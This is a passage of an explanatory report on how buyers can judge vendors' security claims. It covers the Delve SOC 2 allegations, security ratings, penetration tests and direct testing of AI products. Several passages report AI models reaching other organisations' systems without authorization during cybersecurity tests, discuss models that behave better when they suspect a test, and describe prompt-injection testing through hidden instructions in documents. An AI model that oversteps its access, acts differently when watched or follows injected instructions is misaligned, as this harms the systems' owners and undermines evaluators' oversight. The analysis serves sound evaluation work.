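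| Condition | Where it mattered | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| The certifier checks something the applicant did not write | SiteAdvisor's tests and the readings in Gujarat | Weaker if a model only reads documents, stronger if tools test systems |
| The certifier's income does not depend on the verdict | Gujarat and bond ratings | Little change |
| Somebody independently repeats some of the checks | Gujarat | Stronger if the repeat uses new evidence |
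| A weak applicant has to do more to pass than a sound one | Cyber Essentials | Weaker for written answers, little change for tests |
| Buyers can tell strict certifiers from lenient ones | Lizzeri's model and bond ratings | Stronger if somebody publishes certifiers' records, weaker if similar badges multiply |
| A bad result has consequences | Gujarat | Little change |

Automation helped to expose TRUSTe. Edelman notes that SiteAdvisor covered hundreds of thousands of websites, whereas researchers in an earlier study had scored 200 by hand. SiteAdvisor's programs were useful because they observed what websites did, while TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own declarations and on complaints. A language model that grades a vendor's policies would have much the same weakness as TRUSTe, however quickly it worked.

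Replacing a human assessor with a scoring model leaves the certifier with the same reason to pass paying customers, because it still wants next year's fee. The certifier also decides the pass mark, how many times a vendor can resubmit and how much help the vendor gets after failing.

Automation also removes low prices as a warning sign. In Gujarat, an audit that cost less than the laboratory tests it required was probably not a real audit. If software can collect evidence from a vendor's systems at almost no cost, a very low price could mean either that the certifier is efficient or that it checks nothing. To tell which, buyers would have to find out what the software examined.

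Cheaper back-checks could make it riskier for auditors to file false reports. If each report has a 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor who falsifies five has a 67% chance that at least one of them is back-checked. If automation halved the cost of back-checks, the same budget would cover 40% of reports and raise that chance to 92%. But the back-checks must use new evidence, as the colleges did when they took their own samples.

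Even with better checks, a certifier's reputation may change too slowly to protect buyers. TRUSTe's membership deteriorated over several years, whereas automated assessment could admit many weak vendors in a few months. Buyers would find out only after enough of those vendors had breaches, and automation would not make the breaches appear sooner. A sample of back-checks would warn buyers earlier.

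Cyber Essentials may soon show whether written answers are losing their value. *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026), a press release from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), announced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized businesses in November 2026. They now pay £80 to £125 plus tax. The discount does not necessarily make the certificate less informative, because businesses with strong and weak security pay the same lower price, and those with weak security are still supposed to install the missing controls.

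A language model could help a business with weak security answer the basic self-assessment convincingly without installing the required controls. It would help much less with Plus, because the business would still have to pass tests of its systems. If the basic certificate is becoming less informative, its holders' rate of insurance claims should rise relative to that of Plus holders. Insurers could check this by publishing the claim rate and number of policies for each group.

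## What did the accusations against Delve reveal about automated audit reports?

In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a start-up whose software prepares companies for security audits, of writing auditors' conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence. Delve denies it. If the accusation is right, hundreds of vendors had SOC 2 reports that gave buyers no information about the vendors' controls, and a buyer who had only one of those reports would have had trouble noticing the problem.

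### What Delve has admitted and denied

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. In December 2025, an unknown sender emailed several hundred of Delve's customers, claiming that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the spreadsheet had been public by mistake and contained links to draft reports, but that the claims about the audits were false.

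One of those customers, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver, then analysed the leaked files with people from other client companies and published the results on March 18 in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The main allegations and Delve's replies follow.

| Allegation | Delve's reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance | Denied. Delve supplies a draft report, then licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final one | Whether the drafts already contained conclusions |
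| Hundreds of reports share the same text | Partly admitted. Companies adopt standard controls, and auditors provide the templates | Whether the shared test results were true |
| Delve sent customers to firms that approved everyone | Denied. Customers can choose any auditor, and the firms Delve suggests are independent | How often those firms found a problem |
| Delve supplied fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | Denied. These were templates for customers to edit | Whether auditors accepted unedited templates as evidence |

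Most of these replies come from Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*. By that account, the draft report exists before the auditors test anything. This is harmless if the draft only describes the company and lists its controls, but it would seriously breach the auditor's independence if the draft also contained the test results.

Delve's tone changed in April, when Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company removed some audit firms from its network, halted any automation that was involved in auditors' work, and offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. None of this was an admission of fraud, and Kaushik said in the same statement that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen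 the spreadsheet and taken data out of context. That may be true, but it has little bearing on whether the reports were genuine, and Kaushik described the spreadsheet as Delve's own.

Y Combinator, the accelerator that had backed Delve, dropped the company from its directory. Delve's other founder described this as "parting ways". Several well-known customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

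Neither The Tech nor IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary by a security research company, mentions a finding against Delve by a court or regulator. Delve also comes up in coverage of lawsuits over a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the attack came through LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models. One of the first suits, filed on April 1, names only Mercor, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Such a suit concerns how Mercor protected its data, so it could end without any ruling on Delve's reports.

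### What a buyer could have noticed in one report

A SOC 2 Type 2 report includes the company's description of itself and a list of controls with the auditor's test and result for each. According to DeepDelver, everything in Delve's drafts came from a template except what customers supplied: a signature, two or three paragraphs about the company, a network diagram and a chart of key staff.

Some mistakes were visible in a single copy. One control, that the company had cyber insurance, was marked as untestable because there had been no cyber incidents, although an auditor can test it by looking at the policy. Another result had a word missing. One company's report was presented as covering five categories of criteria, including privacy, but it listed controls and tests only for security. Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number in the auditor's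 conclusion.

A careful analyst might have caught the insurance mistake and asked about it. But real audit reports also contain clumsy sentences, and one odd result among dozens of controls would be unlikely to persuade a bank to reject a vendor it needed.

A language model would probably have passed each report too, though nobody has published a test of this. The reports had the expected sections and listed no failed tests. A model told to check whether each result matched its control would have had a better chance of spotting a problem, but even it could not have determined from a report whether every control had worked or nobody had tested them.

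To find that out, a buyer has to ask for the evidence behind the report. McKenzie's *Delve into compliance theatre* describes how a real auditor tests whether a company gets laptops back from departing staff. The auditor asks how many people left during the period and, if the answer is 117, picks perhaps nine of them and asks when each laptop came back. A test like this produces details that a buyer can request, such as the sample size and the dates. (McKenzie has been a compliance officer, and the podcast has carried advertising from Vanta, a possible competitor of Delve.)

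DeepDelver's own sales are a small example of how well such requests work. Many large customers never looked at the company's SOC 2 report. Others asked for its penetration-test report, which didn't exist, or its latest risk assessment, which was Delve's template. The company lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly. This is one anonymous account, but the writer says their own company gave false answers, which makes it less likely that they invented the story.

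The same account includes false yeses of the kind that answering tools were likely to draft from policies a company doesn't follow. Delve's questionnaire tool answered about 70% of one buyer's questions. It said that DeepDelver's company had done a 200-hour penetration test and regularly practiced restoring backups, because the template policies mentioned both. The company had done neither, but it sent the answers anyway. Kaushik later cited the 70% as evidence that Delve's AI worked, but that figure, like Conveyor's 80%, does not measure accuracy.

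### What became visible when someone compared hundreds

The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type 2. DeepDelver searched them for typical sentences and found one about security software on laptops in 493 of the 494. A sentence with a grammatical error appeared in 492.

These are the most quoted figures, but they are weaker evidence than they look. As McKenzie explains, SOC 2 is meant to be a common baseline rather than a study of each company's particular risks, so some shared wording is normal. Each search also matched a single sentence, not a whole report. Some of the files were duplicates or tests, including one that gave the company's name as "g", so there were fewer than 494 real companies.

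The results in the Type 2 reports are harder to explain. In all 259, the auditor's result was that four controls could not be tested. One concerned deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves, and the stated reason was that no customer had left during the period, which DeepDelver puts at three months. In one report, that is entirely believable. Suppose that 95% of companies like these really do go three months without losing a customer. The chance that all 259 would is then:

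0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 1 in 600,000

If the true share were 99%, the chance would be about 7%, so the conclusion depends on how rarely such companies lose customers. But all 259 reports also state that there were no significant personnel changes in key roles and no security incidents. A standard set of controls can explain why every auditor ran the same tests, but not why no company reported any of these events in three months.

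Delve could still answer that these were drafts, and that auditors replaced the default results after doing the tests. DeepDelver anticipated this and compared drafts with the final reports that customers had published. The final report for a company called Ziina differed from the draft only in having the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of the other reports, but doesn't say how many were compared. This part of the accusation is the most worth checking independently, because if the final reports contain the same untested results as the drafts, Delve's main defence fails for those reports, whoever signed them.

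Comparing two reports by eye would not have been enough to spot copying, because company names and logos of different sizes can push the same text onto different pages. A computer can compare the text easily, but the buyer needs at least two reports from the same template. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of all vendors' reports come from one template.

| Reports the buyer holds | Chance that at least two come from the template |
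|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 200 | 91% |

A large bank could therefore find the pattern in its own files, but a small company could not. Vendors usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence, so small buyers can't easily pool them. An assessment platform that already receives reports for many buyers could compare them on behalf of all those buyers. It should compare test results rather than control descriptions to avoid false alarms.

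Copying will also become harder to detect. DeepDelver complains that Delve's product contained almost no AI, and the leaked spreadsheet looks like the input to a simple script that put names into a template. A language model could cheaply reword every report, and a search for repeated sentences would then find nothing. Reports showing that none of 259 companies ever lost a customer would still be suspicious. A more careful forger would vary the results too, and buyers would then have to check the reports against records from other sources.

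### Which part of the problem was automation

Automation increased both the supply of reports and the demand for them, although somebody could have copied the same report by hand and an audit firm doesn't need software to sign whatever it receives. A script made each extra report almost free to produce, so a small company could supply hundreds of customers. On the demand side, McKenzie describes purchasing software that requests a SOC 2 report from every vendor by default, even when nobody at the buyer has decided that it needs one. A start-up asked for a report this way wants the quickest and cheapest one available, particularly if it suspects that nobody will read it.

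The reliability of an audit report also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months used one of two audit firms. Delve's staff told the author's company that no customer had ever failed an audit. If that is true, the reports could not distinguish sound customers from weak ones, because both passed.

Suppose that there are 100 sound vendors and 100 weak ones. A strict auditor passes 90% of the sound vendors and 20% of the weak ones that hire it, while a lenient auditor passes everybody. (These figures are invented.)

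| Which reports the buyer considers | Sound vendors with such a report | Weak vendors with such a report | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, if half of each type hire the lenient auditor | 95 | 60 | 1.6 |
| All reports, if half the sound vendors and 90% of the weak ones hire it | 95 | 92 | 1.03 |
| Only the strict auditor's, in the second case | 45 | 2 | 22.5 |
| Only the lenient auditor's, in the second case | 50 | 90 | 0.6 |

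A SOC 2 report becomes almost worthless when weak vendors can find the lenient auditor and buyers can't tell it from the strict one. If buyers can tell them apart, the strict auditor's reports are excellent evidence. IANS suggests questions that would help buyers do this, including how many clients the auditor has each year, whether it has business ties to the compliance platform, and whether it designed its own tests.

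The 50 sound vendors with lenient reports can't use those reports to show that they are sound. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), Scape, a Delve customer, says that its security controls exist and work independently of Delve. This may well be true, but a weak vendor would say the same, and Scape's compliance report can no longer show whether the claim is true.

Delve's customers could have taken the low price as a warning, but the buyers who later received their reports could not. DeepDelver's company paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole sum had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the two audits. An auditor whom DeepDelver contacted directly offered both audits for less than $2,000. It is hard to see how anyone could do the work for that price, as with the cheap pollution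 audits in Gujarat.

Delve's remedies mostly don't address this side of the problem. Halting automation removes the script, and direct contact between customers and auditors makes it easier to see who does what. But Delve offers to connect customers with the new auditor at no cost to them, so the company under suspicion would still arrange the audit and presumably pay for it. Under the Gujarat reforms, by contrast, the factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

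### What AICPA has changed

The AICPA was already revising the rules for this kind of work when the accusations appeared. On February 5, it announced that it would seek comments on new attestation standards, which govern how accountants examine matters other than financial statements (AICPA, 2026). It issued drafts in February and March, with comments due by June 30 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026). The compliance company Bright Defense expects the drafts to make auditors pay more attention to whether evidence is complete and reliable (*AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*). The drafts do not alter the SOC 2 criteria.

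Separately, the AICPA's ethics committee clarified what independence requires in attestation work, effective June 15, 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*. The magazine also reports accountants' warnings that the push for large numbers of "fast and easy" SOC reports may reduce quality and objectivity.

AICPA then proposed revisions to the SOC 2 criteria themselves in October and November 2026, and comments on the first proposal are open until January 15, 2027. The criteria set out what a vendor's controls should achieve, while the attestation standards and AICPA's code of conduct contain the rules on independence and evidence. Stricter criteria would therefore raise the requirements for honest vendors and auditors, but would not by themselves make it harder for an auditor to sign a report that someone else wrote.

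Existing rules forbade most of what DeepDelver alleges, because they require an auditor to design the tests and reach the conclusions independently. Enforcement is weaker and depends partly on peer review, in which accountants from another firm examine a sample of an auditor's work. AICPA has given peer reviewers guidance on SOC 2 risks, according to Journal of Accountancy. Unlike most buyers, reviewers can see several of one firm's reports, so they can more easily check whether the results sections use identical wording and whether every company reportedly had an uneventful three months.

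## Which evidence can a weak vendor still not produce cheaply?

Evidence is hard if it stays much more difficult for a weak vendor to produce than for a sound one, even with language models. It usually comes from someone other than the vendor, and the vendor usually needs to have the relevant control in place to get a good result. Outside scans, data taken directly from a vendor's systems, thorough penetration tests and product tests can all qualify, but each covers only part of what a buyer needs to know. Insurance records support the use of scans, while the case for the others rests mainly on how they work.

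### Outside-in security ratings

A rating company lists the internet addresses and domains a vendor uses, looks for problems on them and converts the findings into a score, as SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* explains. The scans also pick up problems on employees' computers. For example, a browser reveals its version when it visits a website, and an infected laptop may contact a server that security researchers control.

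The most useful test of these ratings is Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*. The analysts matched Bitsight's ratings with the insurance records of about 12,000 companies from 2018 to 2021. They compared each company's rating at the start of a year with the attacks it reported to insurers during that year. The ratings therefore came before the attacks, but it is unclear whether the questionnaire answers in Marsh McLennan's other study did too.

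| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with companies rated 750 or more |
|---|---|
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

Most badly rated companies reported no incident during the year. The overall incident rate was 2.35%, and the best-rated group's rate cannot have been higher than that. The worst-rated group's rate was 4.8 times the best-rated group's, so it was at most about 11%. A bank that rejected every vendor in the worst-rated group would turn away roughly eight or more vendors without an incident for each one with an incident.

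A buyer can probably learn more from a low rating than from a high one. Marsh McLennan does not give the number of companies in each group, but suppose that 30% are at 750 or more, 30% at 700–750, 20% at 650–700, 17% at 500–650 and 3% below 500. If companies without an incident again count as sound, a rating of 750 or more has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. A rating below 500 has a ratio of about 0.3, which means it is roughly three times as common among companies that had an incident as among those that did not.

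Company size might explain part of this. A large company has more computers where a scan can find faults, and it also has more incidents. In Marsh McLennan's SecurityScorecard study, which used similar data, 1.6% of companies with revenue below $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those above $1 billion. That sixfold difference is larger than the gap between Bitsight's best and worst groups, and Marsh McLennan does not mention adjusting the Bitsight results for size. Until someone makes that adjustment, a buyer should compare a vendor's rating with those of companies of similar size.

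When SecurityScorecard divided its companies by revenue, some of its measures were still associated with incidents, both among the smallest companies and among those with revenue of $100–500 million or above $1 billion. Results for the 559 companies between $500 million and $1 billion were too noisy to interpret. Across the whole sample, the best predictor was the state of employees' computers, followed by how quickly a company installs security updates. SecurityScorecard describes its measures as having "strong predictive power", but it tested only whether each correlation differed from zero, and a weak correlation can pass that test in a sample of about 12,000 companies.

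The two studies also confirm each other less than they seem to. Both used Marsh McLennan's incident records from overlapping years, so many of the same companies probably appear in each. Both rating companies use the results in their marketing. Bitsight had no access to the incident records during the study, which at least prevented it from fitting its ratings to them. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* also reports that Bitsight's ratings predict data breaches, but IHS Markit was selling investment data based on those ratings.

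Patching speed ranked first among the 14 measures that Marsh McLennan found to be associated with incidents, and Bitsight's overall rating ranked only fifth. The overall rating gave the best predictors too little weight, and Bitsight planned to revise it, partly because of the study. Someone would then have to test the new version on later incidents, because a rating adjusted to old data will naturally fit it well.

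A buyer would do better to look at the patching record than at the total score, partly because the patching record predicted incidents best. A weak vendor can renew an expired website certificate in an afternoon, but to earn a good grade for patching it has to install updates promptly for months, which is what the buyer wants. Its other option is to hide its poorly patched machines, for example by moving them to addresses that the rating company does not connect with it.

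The bank could not learn from any scan who can read customers' account records or whether the assistant reveals one customer's balance to another. A young AI company that runs everything on a large cloud provider's machines may also have little for a scan to find, so its high rating would reflect the provider's security more than its own.

### Evidence drawn from live systems

Software can examine a vendor's systems from the inside, if the vendor allows it. It can query a cloud account to find which databases are encrypted, or a login system to find which employees use multi-factor login, and produce the results in a standard format that another program can check.

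FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, is moving towards this kind of evidence. In its traditional process, a vendor writes a long security plan describing how it implements each control, and an outside assessor tests the controls. FedRAMP 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, replaces much of the description with a shorter list of results that a secure service should achieve, called key security indicators. The vendor uses machine-readable data to show that it achieves them, and automates as many of the checks as it can.

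Frequent checks make weaknesses harder to hide. Suppose a vendor's backups fail on 30 days of the year. An auditor who examines one random day has an 8% chance of noticing, and a vendor that knows the date in advance can make sure the backups work that day. An automated daily check would catch the first failure. To pass every day, the vendor would have to fix this weakness and keep its backups working all year.

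This works only if the data comes from the system itself. A language model can write a convincing data file as easily as a convincing paragraph, so a file the vendor exports and emails is still a self-attestation. The bank gets much better evidence if it or an assessor it trusts can read the settings directly from the vendor's cloud account. A weak vendor would then have to falsify the records inside the account.

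The data can also be genuine but incomplete. Suppose a vendor has 80 servers and connects only the best-kept 50 to the checking software. The software finds that all 50 are encrypted and reports 100%, although the true figure could be as low as 62.5%. The bank could catch this by comparing the report's server count with the one on the cloud provider's bill. For laptops, it could compare the count with the number of employees on the payroll. The Cloud Security Alliance would need similar comparisons if it carried out its plan to feed system settings and logs into Valid-AI-ted.

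Assessors can learn little from records about how well some controls work. A log may show that a manager approved a model update at 4:02 p.m. but not whether the manager read the test results first. For such controls, assessors still have to talk to people and examine a few cases.

There is only indirect evidence that data from inside a vendor's systems predicts breaches. The best predictor in the Bitsight study was patching speed, which, like live data from those systems, is a repeated measurement of what a company does.

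### Penetration tests and incident history

A weak vendor cannot pass a thorough penetration test by writing well, because it cannot persuade skilled testers that a flaw they have just exploited does not exist. But it can commission an easy test, since the vendor normally decides which systems the testers may attack, how many days they get and whether they receive a login. Even an excellent test of the software company's public website could reveal nothing about an assistant that reads account records.

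| Test (invented figures) | Sound vendors with no serious flaws found | Weak vendors with no serious flaws found | Likelihood ratio of a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days on the public website | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| Three weeks on the whole product, with a login | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| The longer test, when the vendor commissions three and shows the cleanest | 99% | 27% | 3.7 |

The last row assumes that the three tests are independent. A buyer who reads only "no serious findings" cannot tell which row applies, so it should ask for the scope section before the results section, and ask whether there were other tests in the same period. A large buyer can also choose the testers itself, which addresses selection in the same way as the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat.

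A report that lists several serious flaws may be better evidence than a clean report from a short test, if the same testers later retest and confirm the repairs. Together, the report and the retest show that the testers looked hard and that the vendor fixed what they found. Many buyers' scoring rules would probably penalize such a report.

A vendor cannot undo a breach, but it can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose sound vendors have a 10% chance of an incident each year and detect 90% of them, while weak vendors have a 30% chance and detect 30%. Both then detect incidents at the same rate:

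10% × 90% = 30% × 30% = 9%

Even if every vendor reports everything it knows, an incident report in this example has a likelihood ratio of 1. The bank would learn more by asking how the vendor looks for incidents and how long it took to find the last one.

AI developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access to the real internet.

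Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had unintentionally left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If the method caught only half of such incidents, it would find all four 6% of the time, so it probably catches most incidents that resemble these. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents, particularly since Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search.

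Some incidents become public whether or not the vendor reports them, because a regulator publishes a notice or criminals offer the stolen data for sale. A buyer who finds one that the vendor left out has reason to doubt the vendor's other answers.

### Testing the AI product directly

The bank can test the assistant directly instead of relying on anyone's description of it. It could create fictional customers, log in as one and try to get another's balance. It could also upload a document containing hidden instructions and see whether the assistant follows them. An independent evaluator can do the same for many buyers at once, and AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, includes tests of this kind.

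The number of attempts limits how much a good result can show. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* attempts without a failure, the bank can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1% for 300 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are much weaker evidence than 300 different tricks, because an assistant that resists the first version will probably resist the rest.

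Language models let a vendor write answers with almost no effort, but they also make it easy for a buyer to check whether those answers are true, at least for behaviour the buyer can reach from a test account. A model can generate thousands of attacks, run them and pick out the replies that an analyst should read.

A weak vendor has fewer ways to imitate a good result. It could block only the attacks in well-known test sets, give the bank a better-protected demo, or make the product recognise test accounts. The bank can counter most of this by writing some of its own tests and running them on the version that customers use. Tests of a standard version may also miss the biggest risk, which is what happens after the bank connects the assistant to its own records.

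Good results go out of date because the vendor may switch to a new language model, change the assistant's instructions or connect it to another tool, and any of these changes can accidentally break a safeguard. If the vendor makes one significant change a month and each has a 5% chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance that the safeguard survives a year is 0.95¹², or 54%. A penetration test also goes out of date, but a vendor can replace the model behind an assistant by editing one setting, whereas it rarely replaces its whole network in an afternoon.

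The bank should therefore keep its tests and rerun them after every significant change, which is inexpensive once they are automated. It also needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce such changes. It should use the test results, rather than written evidence, to settle the questions the tests cover, because in Vaccari's model a moderate increase in verification could backfire when the remaining doubt was still settled by written evidence.

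A test account doesn't show how the vendor operates internally, such as how long it keeps the bank's data or whether its engineers read customers' conversations. Somebody has to inspect the vendor's internal operations to find that out.

### Evaluators inside an AI company

Many vendors build on Anthropic's Claude models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that six researchers from METR, an outside evaluator, had started to receive "employee-like access". They have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

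Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic show why a second reader with more evidence is useful, even one that reaches the same verdict. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, which had also seen non-public material, agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and its summary counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own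 tests of the model.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, gives METR's view of a different risk, that Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote it before METR had employee-like access, using only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not exercise that right or redact anything.

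They also agreed that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore have correctly concluded that the risk was low while trusting the monitoring too much.

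The reason for a verdict affects how long a buyer can rely on it. If the risk is low because the safeguards work well, the verdict may hold for the next model too. If it is low because the current model is not capable enough to do serious harm, the verdict may expire with the next release.

Deeper access has not solved the problem of sharing what evaluators find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, rather than only the narrow categories it had described in October. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

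In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, an awkward finding for Anthropic to publish.

When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland, wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Readers of the assessment, much like readers of a SOC 2 report, rely on the examiner because they cannot see what the examiner saw.

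Whether METR deserves that reliance is disputed. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. According to SE Gyges, METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

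The point about access is the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank, which has to admit its regulator's examiners, Anthropic can end the arrangement because it is voluntary. The worry that METR is too close to Anthropic is also reasonable, but METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply approve what it is given. However, they don't show that METR would notice a serious danger. In October, METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

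All this evidence is indirect for the bank, because these evaluators study large dangers at the company that makes the model, not the assistant that a software company has built with it. Few vendors could accommodate six resident examiners, but the bank could apply the principle on a small scale by sending one analyst to the vendor for a day to choose a few records and ask the engineers about them.

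### When a model suspects a test

Inside access also matters because an AI model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave better because of it, but the possible loss of information is large. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a test, while a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time when it suspects nothing and 95% of the time when it suspects a test. If it never suspects one, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5. If it suspects one 90% of the time, it passes about 88% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.1. (These figures are invented and describe something close to the worst case.)

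Evaluators with inside access have an advantage here because they can examine records of real use, which contains fewer cues that a model is being tested. They can also check how well the company's monitoring works, which matters more if good behaviour in tests proves little.

The bank's own tests are less vulnerable, because an assistant that cannot tell a customer's request from an instruction hidden in a document will fail whether or not it detects the test. Detection matters most for misconduct that a model could avoid during a test, so the bank should also review a sample of the assistant's real conversations after the purchase.

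### How the types of evidence compare

The costs in this table are judgements based on how each type of evidence works, since nobody has measured them separately for sound and weak vendors.

| Evidence | Cost to a sound vendor | Cost to a weak vendor | Who gathers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-in rating | Almost nothing | Low for website settings, high for a good patching record | A rating company | Covers only what is visible from the internet |
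| Data from live systems | Moderate to set up, then low | High if an outsider reads the systems directly, low if the vendor exports a file | The buyer, an assessor or the vendor | Leaves out systems that nobody connected |
| Penetration test | The testers' fee and a few repairs | The fee and many repairs, or only the fee if the scope is narrow | Testers, usually hired by the vendor | The vendor chooses the scope and which report to show |
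| Incident history | Low if it keeps good logs | High for a breach that is already public, low for one it never looked for | The vendor, regulators and journalists | Careless vendors detect fewer of their incidents |
| Direct test of an AI product | Low, mainly a test account | High, unless it can recognise the test | The buyer or an independent evaluator | Lapses when the vendor changes the model or its setup |
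| Evaluators inside the company | Very high | Very high, with a greater risk of exposure | An outside organisation with the company's permission | Others cannot check the evidence, and few vendors can offer it |

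## Can penalties and insurance make a cheap answer credible?

A penalty can make an answer credible even if it takes almost no effort to produce, as long as vendors think they will probably be caught and penalized for a false one. The best evidence comes from the Pentagon, which has compared contractors' security self-assessment scores with its own reviewers' scores. Contracts and insurance can also create penalties, but liability limits and small vendors' lack of money often weaken them.

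### When a lie stops paying

Suppose a false yes would win a weak vendor a contract worth $200,000 in profit, and the vendor would owe $2 million if anyone discovered the lie. Lying pays only if:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the lie still earns the vendor $100,000 on average. With a 20% chance, it loses the vendor $200,000 on average. The lie breaks even at a 10% chance of detection ($200,000 ÷ $2 million). Above that, even an unscrupulous vendor does better by telling the truth, which makes a yes more credible even though it still takes no effort to write.

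Some weak vendors have more to gain than others, so a yes becomes more informative gradually as detection improves. In the table, weak vendors' gains range evenly from $0 to $400,000, and 95% of sound vendors say yes. (These figures are invented.)

| Chance of detection | Weak vendors that say yes | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance a vendor is sound after a yes, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
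| 0% | 100% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 5% | 75% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 15% | 25% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 20% | 0% | No limit | 100% |

The last row assumes that every vendor knows whether it has the control. In practice, some would still say yes by mistake.

Automation can make detection more likely without changing the penalty. Suppose a vendor gives 20 customers the same false answer, and each has a 1% chance of discovering it. If customers keep their discoveries to themselves, the expected penalty is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000, per contract. If an assessment platform alerts all 20 as soon as one finds out, the chance of detection rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The expected penalty is then about $364,000 per contract, which is more than the vendor gains by lying.

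A language model could also compare a vendor's answers over time. Suppose a vendor said last year that it compared checksums, but writes this year that it only began doing so in March. Last year's answer was then false. But an answering tool that draws on a single store of documents will give every buyer the same false answer every year. Comparing answers would then reveal nothing, and buyers would need a record from another source.

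### How MORSECORP's false score came to light

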